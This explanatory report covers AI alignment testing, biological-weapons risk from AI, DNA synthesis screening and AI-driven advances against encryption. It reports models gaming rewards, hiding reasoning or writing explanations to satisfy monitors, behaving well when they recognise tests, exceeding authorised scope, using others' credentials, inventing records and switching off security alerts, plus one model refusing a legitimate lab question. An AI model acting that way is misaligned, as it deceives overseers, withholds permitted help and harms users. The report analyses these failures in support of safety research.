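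The sources' main technical worries were that reinforcement learning teaches models to game their rewards and get round restrictions, and that the most advanced internal models increasingly conceal their reasoning or write explanations designed to satisfy human monitors. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* quotes one researcher's prediction that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". The sources also described tests in which the systems had been difficult or, at times, impossible to control.

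Axios did not name its sources, and people "familiar with internal discussions" may not all have been employees. Outsiders also can't tell how many of them saw the tests themselves, or how many of their thousands of colleagues share their view. The account of concealed reasoning fits what OpenAI had published about Astra. The claim that some models were at times impossible to control goes well beyond the published evidence, and deserves less confidence until someone releases the test records. Greg Casar, a Democratic US representative, responded that Americans should hear directly from the employees. Testimony under their own names would make the claims much easier to assess.

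OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that a model isn't safe just because it stays inside the company, and that Anthropic might delay or withhold releases at its own expense. It had already delayed pretraining for a recent model to strengthen security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. The replies quoted in these reports don't dispute the concerns. Anthropic's point about internal models is correct, since an internal model did most of the damage in July, but it also supports the sources who want training to stop.

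### What better alignment scores can show

Newer models also do better on many alignment tests, sometimes by a large margin. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and Astra did so in none, according to OpenAI's announcement of the model.

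Such a result is encouraging but limited. No failures in 100 runs, for example, would still be compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%, which is high for a model that runs millions of tasks. OpenAI also built the test around a well-known incident, and a model that recognises the situation may behave well only there. In AISI's simulated test, by contrast, Astra attacked software suppliers more often than Sol did. Six days after release, OpenAI revised the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

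Reduced monitorability also makes some of the scores harder to interpret. In OpenAI's simulation of coding tasks, Astra received 34 of the more serious flags and Sol received 73. If the monitor had caught 90% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 42% of Astra's, the two models would have misbehaved equally often, about 81 times each. Detection is unlikely to fall that far for overt actions, which leave traces whatever the model writes. Such a fall is more plausible for misbehaviour that a monitor recognises mainly from the stated motive. Astra therefore probably improved less than the flags suggest, though some of the improvement is likely to be real.

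Models that scored higher in Hsu and Arnesen's test also tended to do better in real use, which is the best reason not to dismiss these tests. Alignment scores can still help a developer compare models on a known kind of failure. They are much weaker evidence of how a model would act in an unfamiliar situation where it believed nobody was watching, which is when a serious loss of control would be most likely.

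### Proposed responses

The simplest precaution is to keep the programs that grade a model during training from seeing its chain of thought. Training then does not directly reward the model for making its reasoning look good. The developer gives up the chance to correct bad reasoning but can see it more clearly. Some pressure will remain because, as Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out, developers turn the misbehaviour they catch into new tests and then improve their models on those tests. Over several generations of models, this could select for misbehaviour that the monitors miss.

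More realistic tests would give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. Anthropic now builds scenarios from real internal transcripts and runs them on realistic infrastructure. OpenAI takes anonymised conversations from real use, has a new model continue them, and uses another model to simulate tool responses. Mistakes in these simulated responses can still reveal the test. Tests also have to become more realistic with each generation of models, which will get harder if models learn to spot artificial details faster than people can remove them. There is some evidence that the effort is worthwhile, as OpenAI found that, for long-running agents, better results on tests built from real incidents led to safer behaviour in use.

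Developers can avoid much of the problem by studying what models do in real work, as *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* does. OpenAI discovered this way that an agent had switched off security alerts because it interpreted a user's instruction not to send Slack messages as covering them, a failure few people would have thought to test for. But developers can't wait for a catastrophic failure to happen in real use, and monitors may miss the rare failures that come before one. User conversations are also private, and OpenAI acknowledges that companies usually can't share them, so evidence from real use is the hardest for outsiders to check.

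Examining a model's internal representations is the most direct way to counter concealment, because it doesn't depend on what the model writes. In Anthropic's audits, it revealed awareness of being tested that a reader of the transcripts could have missed. The method is still imprecise, since researchers have to interpret the patterns they find and may overlook others. It could also lose its value if developers trained models to produce reassuring patterns, just as scoring the chain of thought can teach a model to hide its plans. Developers would do better to use these readings only to check models after training. They would also do better to publish, as cheema asks, how awareness affects behaviour as well as how often it occurs.

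OpenAI also gives AI agents large amounts of computing power to search for situations where a model misbehaves. These agents have found models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost data without telling the user. OpenAI wants these audits to become a core part of its safety cases, but says no single method is enough and that combining several gives stronger evidence.

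Agreement between several methods is stronger evidence that a model is safe when the methods fail for different reasons. If three methods each miss 30% of dangerous models and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only 2.7% of them (0.3³). If they miss the same models because those models recognise that they are being checked, the combined figure could be close to 30%. Developers should therefore give more weight to a result supported by both a model's internal representations and a record of its real use than to one supported by several tests that the model could recognise in the same way.

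## Help with biological weapons

A biological weapon uses a virus, a bacterium or a toxin from a living organism to harm people. AISI can test a model's hacking ability by letting it attack a simulated network, but nobody can safely test a model's ability to help make a biological weapon by letting it help make one. Developers instead infer the danger from written tests, laboratory exercises with harmless materials, and expert opinion. The results conflict, because models outscore most virologists on questions about laboratory problems, yet in the largest public laboratory trial, novices with AI were no more likely to finish the work than novices without it.

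### Three separate concerns

"AI bio is not one thing", David Manheim, founder of a research group on long-term risks, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* The most discussed concern is that AI could help a novice make a known biological agent. Successful biological attacks have been very rare, partly because people who want to commit them seldom have the expertise and resources. Dario Amodei fears that AI will close this gap. University of Cambridge researchers found that Boko Haram militants had already used several chatbots for weapons engineering as well as propaganda, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

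AI could also help an expert team make a new biological agent. Far fewer people could attempt this, but the result might be worse than any known disease. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked several attempts to use its models by people who may have wanted to turn pathogens into weapons. Some of the requests seem to have come from state laboratories abroad, according to enikos.gr's Greek account of a *New York Times* analysis. The purpose of such requests is hard to establish, because a vaccine researcher may ask the same questions as a weapons researcher.

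The third concern is biological design tools. These models are trained on data on DNA, proteins or cells instead of ordinary text, and they propose new biological sequences. A novice would gain little from one, since someone still has to make and test what it designs, but a skilled team might gain a lot.

All three concerns are about people misusing AI. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* notes that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project by itself.

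### What the developers have concluded

In July 2025 OpenAI gave a High rating for biology to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could operate a computer. Under OpenAI's framework, that rating means a model can meaningfully help someone with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, and applied the rating as a precaution. Anthropic and Google also strengthened their safeguards in 2025. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* explains that the companies could no longer rule out their models helping people with little scientific background to develop such weapons.

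OpenAI gave the same High rating to GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra that it released in November 2026. The High level covers a wide range of capability, so OpenAI's models could have become much more useful to an attacker between the two releases without a change in rating. To reach Critical, a model would have to do something like help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat.

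Anthropic's thresholds similarly separate help with known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) from help with novel ones (CB-2). Anthropic treats CB-1 as reached. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it warned that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2.

These two statements are compatible if Mythos 5 mainly speeds up work that a capable team could already do. But a team that works much faster can try more ideas, and at some point the extra speed might let it succeed at something it would otherwise have abandoned. No single test score marks that point, so the decision depends heavily on the judgement of Anthropic's staff and the experts it consults.

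Much of the public evidence comes from written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test, made by the nonprofit SecureBio, has 322 difficult questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. About three dozen leading experts took parts of it and averaged 22%, Hindustan Times reports. Novices with AI scored 28%, while the latest models working alone scored 55 to 61%, about as well as teams of top virologists. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026).

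The novices' score came from a study by Scale Labs, SecureBio and university researchers, in which people without expertise worked through biosecurity problems on a computer. Those with AI consistently beat those with only internet search, and beat trained experts on several benchmarks. Most said they had little difficulty getting the information they needed despite the models' safeguards. But on the virology test, novices with AI scored only about half as high as the best models did alone. Differences between the models may explain some of that gap, but novices may also fail to ask for the right thing or recognise a good answer.

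These results justify precautions, because a model that can diagnose a failed experiment could replace some of the help a novice would otherwise need from an expert. They don't show how often a novice using such a model would succeed in the lab.

### The laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before being randomly assigned to one of two groups. One group of 77 could use AI and the internet, while the other 76 could use only the internet. The AI group had the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

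From June to August 2025, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their tasks modeled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the virus they made was harmless. The three core steps were growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing the virus. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which supplies they needed. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

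Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). If two more AI users had succeeded, the AI group would have led by 7.8% to 6.6%. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site's paper on the trial, acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could swing the result.

The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759). If AI made no difference, the AI group would still do at least this well about three times in four, so the data show no sign of a benefit on this measure. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate, so the data are compatible with AI substantially raising or lowering the success rate.

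The trial was too small to reliably detect many effects that would matter. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the actual rates were far lower. They calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Given the internet group's results, doubled odds would mean a success rate of about 12%, or nine or ten people in the AI group.

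Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. This is the best single estimate from the trial, but they designed the analysis after the results were in, and the interval includes the possibility of no effect.

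More detailed results also favoured AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI users finished about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of them a larger share of the AI group succeeded. AI seems to have helped people start and get further, though very few in either group reached the end.

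Over the eight weeks, participants with AI grew less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, says in Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

### What the trial can't settle about 2026 models

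The AI models used in the trial are now more than a year old. The newest of them, Claude Opus 4.1, became available in the trial's last week, and OpenAI and Anthropic have each released several stronger generations since. Users have also had another year of practice.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined how far the old models' errors held the novices back. The team, from SecureBio and the American research institute RAND, looked at one planning step in the DNA task, which needed no manual skill because participants could do it entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as passing this step, but only 12 of the group finished the task, which made poor laboratory technique look like the main obstacle.

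The laboratory notebooks showed that many participants had requested both right and wrong materials, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used a combination of materials and a method that could have worked. Since 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate at the hands-on stage was 41% instead of 21%.

Those 29 people may have been more capable than the rest, so 41% could be too high for an average novice. But the reanalysis is good evidence that wrong AI advice was part of the problem, and developers can correct wrong advice far more easily than they can improve a novice's manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle badly written questions much better.

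They conclude that future trials could find a larger benefit. This is plausible, but testing a new model on old questions doesn't show how many more novices would have finished. Some might have got past the planning step and then failed at a later one. The earlier trial had only nine successes to compare, so a new one would need many more participants or easier tasks.

The trial also left out obstacles that a real attacker would face. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. Hong and colleagues warn against reading the results as evidence that a novice could set up a laboratory or complete such a project alone, or as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

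### Whether practical skill is still a barrier

Many biologists think the need for practical skill, which written tests can't measure, protects the public more than any shortage of information does. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* points out that published instructions for most relevant techniques have existed for decades. People learn laboratory work by watching a mentor and failing repeatedly. Even learning to move small amounts of liquid accurately can take a student more than 50 attempts. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, similarly argues that it takes experience to know why a delicate experiment failed and what to change next time.

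History supports them to some extent. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 13 people with nerve gas in Tokyo in 1995, had money and trained scientists, but its attempts to use biological weapons failed.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) reply in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so relying on a lack of experience is a poor security strategy. The trial gives this view some support. Experts had expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the novices managed it without AI or a teacher. But the other core tasks proved much harder than expected.

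Automation could also reduce the need for manual skill. OpenAI's GPT-5 ran 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory and cut the cost of making one protein by 40%, according to Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist*. Novices don't normally have access to such laboratories, and the operators could screen their customers as DNA suppliers do.

Practical skill is therefore still a barrier, but a less dependable one than before. The low success rate in the trial suggests that any single novice would probably fail. But some people in both groups did finish in eight weeks with no teacher, so the risk would be greater if AI persuaded many more people to try.

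### Biological design tools

In August 2026 researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported that AI had helped design complete, working genomes. They used two models called Evo, which learn patterns in DNA much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that sixteen of the designs became bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and that these killed *E. coli*. Doctors may one day use such viruses to treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

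This is still a long way from a threat to people. Bacteriophages don't infect human cells, and bacteria are cheap and quick to grow, so researchers can make many designs and keep the few that work. There is no comparable test of how a new virus would spread between people. A design tool also needs good examples to learn from, and Evo's training data excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants.

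The result still matters because it shows that a model can design a whole virus that works. According to enikos.gr, Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, thinks chatbots such as Claude have so far had a fairly limited effect on biological risk, but that models built for biological research could change this. These specialized models are also harder to regulate through the largest AI companies. Hindustan Times notes that a fairly small model can design new sequences if it is trained on detailed biological data, so a university or a small company could build one.

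### Where the responses act

RAND warns that no single safeguard can stop someone from using AI to try to develop a weapon. The proposed responses work at different stages, and they differ in whether they still help when the attacker uses an open-weight model:

| Response | What it makes harder | Effect if the attacker uses an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and filters | Getting advice from a company's model | Little or none, since users can often remove them |
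| Vetted access | Getting a version with fewer refusals | None |
| Limits on training data | Building dangerous knowledge into a model | Some, unless someone adds the missing data |
| Screening of DNA orders | Obtaining the physical material | Unchanged |
| Detection, vaccines and hospital readiness | Causing mass casualties | Unchanged |

Refusals and filters act earliest, when someone asks for advice. They also block legitimate work. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher's blog post, describes asking several models about a method of preparing patient samples for genetic testing. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while its predecessor and four leading open-weight models answered. A molecular biologist graded the answers and gave the two best open-weight models 85% and the older Claude model 75%.

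One question and one grader are weak evidence of the models' relative quality, but the case illustrates two objections. The refusal delayed an honest researcher, and someone with bad intentions could have obtained the same answer from an open-weight model. AISI found that such models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months on hacking tasks. If the lag in biology is similar, a filter on a company's model gives months of protection against any particular ability. That time helps only if governments and suppliers use it to strengthen the later barriers.

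Vetted access is meant to reduce the burden on researchers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all check users who want access to their models' advanced biological abilities, and monitor accounts for suspicious behaviour. The UK is also setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab to speed up medical research and prevent misuse, with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind plans to give the lab trusted access to its models. Vetting works best for scientists at known institutions. It is less useful against a state laboratory, whose staff may have excellent credentials, and it could exclude honest researchers in poorer countries who can't easily prove who they are.

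Leaving dangerous material out of the training data protects against jailbreaks, which can't extract knowledge the model never learned. It is also one of the few safeguards that remain when a developer releases a model's parameters. But much of the relevant biology is also needed for medicine, so a developer that removes too much will weaken the model for everyone. A skilled user could also train an open-weight model on the missing data.

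### Screening DNA orders

An attacker with good advice still needs physical material. Laboratories often order synthetic DNA by post, and in 2002 scientists showed that they could make a virus from it. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the first efforts to prevent misuse to that experiment.

Jason Gammack, whose company makes synthetic DNA, describes how suppliers usually screen orders in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. They compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences. If something matches, they investigate the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Many suppliers do this voluntarily, but screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it may win business from those that screen.

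On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter policy for the United States. It replaces ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, which also applied only to federally funded research. Under the new policy, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main requirements:

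- Suppliers must check their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified.
- They must report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- Benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory, must refuse any job that verified software has not authorised, apart from limited offline use.

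A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from suppliers that don't screen. Kevin Esvelt of MIT hopes suppliers will extend the checks to all customers, but he criticises the minimum order length and some vague wording (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy doesn't cover the many synthesisers already in use. NIST has a lot to do quickly and may not get enough money for it.

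Congress could close the largest gap. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* reports that Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill in January that would direct the Commerce Department to require gene synthesis providers to screen both orders and customers. The House has a related bill, and California is considering its own law. Mandatory screening has unusually broad support. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in signing an open letter supporting it in June, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). AI companies have their own reason to support screening, since it places part of the burden on another industry, but that doesn't weaken the case for it.

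The UK government published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers in October 2024. The European Commission proposed binding rules in its draft Biotech Act in December 2025. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want to sell in the United States. That incentive would be stronger if the rules covered the whole American market.

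Screening technology would need to improve even if every supplier used it. Database checks can catch orders that resemble known threats, but design tools may produce dangerous sequences that don't resemble any. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the targets of Sentinel Bio, a funder that also supported the novice trial. By 2030, Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Up to a fifth of suppliers could still skip a check when the first target is met, so it also wants to make it hard for attackers to tell which suppliers those are.

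Screening is still the most useful of these measures against a novice, because it works whichever model the novice used. It is much less useful against a state that can make its own DNA.

### Detection and preparedness

The last defences limit the harm once someone has released an agent. Gronvall considers DNA screening necessary but only one tool among many, and wants more money for vaccines and hospital readiness. This spending would also help against natural outbreaks, so it would be worthwhile even if the fears about AI are exaggerated. But a vaccine against a known disease might not work against a newly designed one, so preparation for new agents depends on how quickly scientists can develop a vaccine and factories can produce it.

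Early detection gives health officials more time to respond. A startup called Radical Numerics says its AI model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. For now this is the company's own claim. Officials also need a detector accurate enough to act on, and engineered pathogens are so rare that even a small error rate would make almost every alarm false. If one sample in a million contained an engineered pathogen and the detector wrongly flagged one harmless sample in a thousand, there would be about a thousand false alarms for each real one.

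## Advances in mathematics and the security of encryption

On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, told operators of sensitive government systems to immediately speed up their move to new encryption. AI was part of the reason. Frontier AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries that, according to the NSA (2026), "impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agency called these discoveries, together with the prospect of quantum computers, a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information.

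The NSA did not name the companies or the encryption methods, or say what an attack would cost or whether it would need a quantum computer. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other US agencies said recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", as reported in The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). That wording does not rule out an immediate threat to a few systems.

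The British position was similar. Richard Horne of the NCSC urged organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to move faster, but recommended "a measured approach" for most users (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

Two days before the warning, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the new encryption that the NSA wants people to adopt, and some reports connected the two. But Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reports that, according to a US official, the warning concerned a different discovery. That account fits the NSA's wording better, since Anthropic's attack doesn't threaten any system in use.

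Matthew Prince, who runs Cloudflare, wrote, "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal," according to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*. His comment suggests the undisclosed finding is serious, but outsiders can't check it.

### Why encryption depends on unsolved mathematics

Public-key encryption lets strangers communicate secretly over an open network. Each person publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to them, and keeps a second, private key for decrypting it. In RSA, one of the most widely used methods, the private key stays secret only because finding the prime factors of a large number is hard.

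A toy RSA key starts with two primes, 61 and 53, which multiply to 3233. The public key is 3233 and a second number, here 17. To encrypt the number 65, a sender divides 65^17 by 3233 and keeps the remainder, 2790. To decrypt it, the owner uses the private number 2753, dividing 2790^2753 by 3233 to get a remainder of 65.

The private number comes from the two primes. When it is multiplied by 17 and the result is divided by (61 − 1) × (53 − 1), or 3120, the remainder is 1. Anyone who can split 3233 into 61 and 53 can therefore calculate the private number. Finding those two primes takes at most 16 divisions, one for each prime up to 53.

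A real key often has 617 digits. The best published method for an ordinary computer would need roughly 2^112 steps to factor it, which would take about 165 million years at a billion billion steps per second. But nobody has proved that a much faster method is impossible, and the key is safe only as long as no attacker knows such a method.

In 1994, Peter Shor found a much faster method for quantum computers. These machines use quantum effects to solve certain problems quickly, but none is yet large enough to break real keys. Shor's method works by finding a hidden repeating pattern, as Schneier explains in *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* (2024). A similar insight for ordinary computers would be much worse, because attackers already have them. The rumours before the NSA's warning were mainly about such a discovery, according to Mediasat's *Cryptographers form a group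 to help respond if internet encryption is broken* (2026), but nobody has published one.

### How quickly AI has improved at mathematics

FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI, contains difficult problems with answers that a computer can check. When its hardest tier launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43.

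The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. But errors can't explain most of the rise. Even if 42% of the hardest tier had been unsolvable as written, a perfect model could still have scored about 58%.

Research mathematics requires proofs, which are harder to check than answers. In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. People still have to confirm that the Lean version states the same theorem as the manuscript, but once they have, errors in the reasoning are very unlikely. OpenAI warned that results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

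OpenAI later claimed that the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard certain problems must be, is false. A claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, also appeared in November. To settle either question, specialists would have to work through the proofs, or a computer would have to check formal versions that specialists agree state the right theorem.

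### Why a famous theorem may not break a code

Even if both claims are correct, neither would by itself let anyone read encrypted messages. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is about puzzles in which a computer must set each of m variables to true or false to satisfy a list of short conditions. Trying every combination takes 2^m steps. The hypothesis is that the exponent must grow in proportion to m, whatever method is used.

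An attacker can write factoring as a puzzle of this kind, but the puzzle would have at least a million variables, because multiplying two 1,024-bit primes by the school method involves about a million multiplications of single bits. A method that took only 2^√m steps for m variables would be a far greater improvement than disproving the hypothesis requires. It would still take about 2^1000 steps to factor the key, compared with 2^112 for the method attackers already have.

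A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would help an attacker even less. Mathematicians worked out long ago what would follow if the hypothesis were true, and anyone can already try a factoring method that relies on it. If the method works, the attacker has the factors and doesn't need the proof. The techniques in a proof might lead to a better attack, but that would be a separate discovery.

Results aimed directly at encryption are better evidence of the danger. In July Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found a stronger attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or published a program. The model also sped up an attack on a simplified version of the AES cipher, with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. Neither result affected a system in use, but the model found an attack on HAWK that specialists had missed. Researchers had been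 able to test HAWK for weaknesses since 2022, and it had passed two rounds of expert review, according to qtonicquantum's *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS*.

### Anthropic's attack on the replacement methods

Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers but is meant to resist attacks by quantum ones. NIST, the US standards agency, published the main standards for it in 2024. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures. Both rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

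The underlying problem resembles school algebra. Someone picks several hundred secret numbers and publishes many equations involving them, each with a small random error. A computer could solve for the secrets almost at once if there were no errors, but no known method is fast enough when there are. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep keys small by using equations built from repeating patterns, which is why their lattices are called "structured".

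On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some structured problems, found by unreleased Claude models. According to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*, its running time is quasi-polynomial under certain assumptions about how the problem grows. This means that the cost eventually rises much more slowly than an exponential, but it can still be higher at the sizes people use. Invented formulas show how:

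| Problem size n | Steps with an older method, 2^n | Steps with a new method, 2^((log₂ n)³) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^256 | 2^512 |
| 1,024 | 2^1024 | 2^1000 |
| 4,096 | 2^4096 | 2^1728 |

In this example, the new method is far worse at 256, about equal at 1,024 and far better at 4,096. Real keys are at the small end of such a scale. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 independent cryptographers, estimated that breaking even the smallest versions of the two standards this way would take more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits.

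Anthropic published machine-checked proofs with the papers, according to Anews' *Anthropics AI finds weak spot in future encryption* (2026). Keegan Ryan, an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits, points out that such findings are hard to verify because the quantum computers they target don't exist. A machine-checked proof partly answers this objection because it can show that the method works in theory, but the resources an attack would need on a real machine can still only be estimated.

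CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. The important question is whether an improved attack could require less computation than existing attacks at real key sizes. Anthropic still calls ML-KEM and ML-DSA two of the strongest public-key methods available, but has less long-term confidence in structured lattices.

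### Whether to migrate anyway

The replacement methods also rest on unproved assumptions, and earlier candidates have failed suddenly. In 2022 researchers used one ordinary computer to break SIKE, a method designed to resist quantum computers, in less than an hour. They used a 1997 theorem whose author had not been thinking about cryptography, according to Interesting Engineering's *Decades-old math theorem cracks US government encryption algorithm*. AI could make such failures more common because a model can try old theorems from distant fields much faster than a person can.

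The case for moving to lattice-based encryption is still strong. A large enough quantum computer would certainly break RSA and the elliptic-curve methods that protect much of today's internet traffic, whereas the only attack on lattices is theoretical and useless at the sizes used in practice. CIRG therefore advises organisations not to wait, and is quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* as arguing that delay would prolong the use of systems "that can be broken with far fewer quantum resources". The same article reports a paper from 23 November in which AI made the theoretical quantum attack on RSA more efficient, so the old methods are getting weaker too.

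Organisations can reduce the risk with a hybrid, which combines two encryption methods so that an attacker has to break both. If each method had an independent 5% chance of failing over the next 20 years, the chance of both failing would be 0.25%. But many current hybrids pair a lattice method with an elliptic-curve method, so once a quantum computer could break the elliptic curve, security would depend on the lattice method alone.

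CIRG therefore wants NIST to standardise methods based on more varied mathematics, even if they are less efficient. One option is unstructured lattices, which lack the repeating patterns. The three other papers Anthropic released that day increased confidence in unstructured lattices, but methods based on them are slower. Even structured lattices need much more data than the methods they replace. Setting up a key takes 2,272 bytes with ML-KEM, compared with 64 with an elliptic curve (Patton and Schwabe, 2025, *Prepping for post-quantum*).

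The NCSC wants large organisations to plan their move to post-quantum cryptography by 2028, move their most important systems by 2031 and finish by 2035. US agencies must use post-quantum key agreement on their most important systems by the end of 2030 and post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031, and their other systems must follow by 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*.

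Those deadlines may be hard to meet. ExecutiveGov's *GAO* reports that congressional auditors found none of 24 federal agencies fully prepared, partly because many didn't know where they used vulnerable encryption. The public report is based on a confidential one from September 2025, so some agencies may have made progress since.

### Data recorded now and read later

An attacker can copy encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once a method exists. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting traffic for this purpose. Migrating to new encryption protects only what people send afterward, and nothing can secure messages that an attacker has already recorded.

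SMU's *PQC topics* (2025) gives a simple rule for when this matters, proposed by the cryptographer Michele Mosca. Let X be the number of years the data must stay secret, Y the years needed to migrate, and Z the years until someone can break the old encryption. Data is at risk if

X + Y > Z

Suppose a hospital must keep each record secret for 20 years and needs five years to migrate to quantum-resistant encryption, and a quantum computer able to break its current encryption arrives in ten years. An attacker who copied a record today could read it in year 10, a decade before the need for secrecy ends. A record sent just before the hospital finished migrating would need protection until year 25, so it would be exposed for 15 years.

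AI could shorten the time until current encryption can be broken, either by reducing the size of quantum computer an attack needs or by finding an attack that works on ordinary computers. That time would then be harder to predict, because researchers can watch the progress of quantum hardware but may have no warning of a mathematical discovery. An intelligence service that found a fast method could also keep it secret while everyone else went on using broken encryption.

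Replacing signature methods is in one respect less urgent than replacing key agreement, because an attacker can't forge a signature until they can break the method behind it. It is therefore reasonable for the US to require new key agreement a year before new signatures. Some devices are an exception, because they check software updates with a signature method built permanently into a chip. If that method is broken, the owner may have to replace the hardware.

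### Making encryption easier to replace

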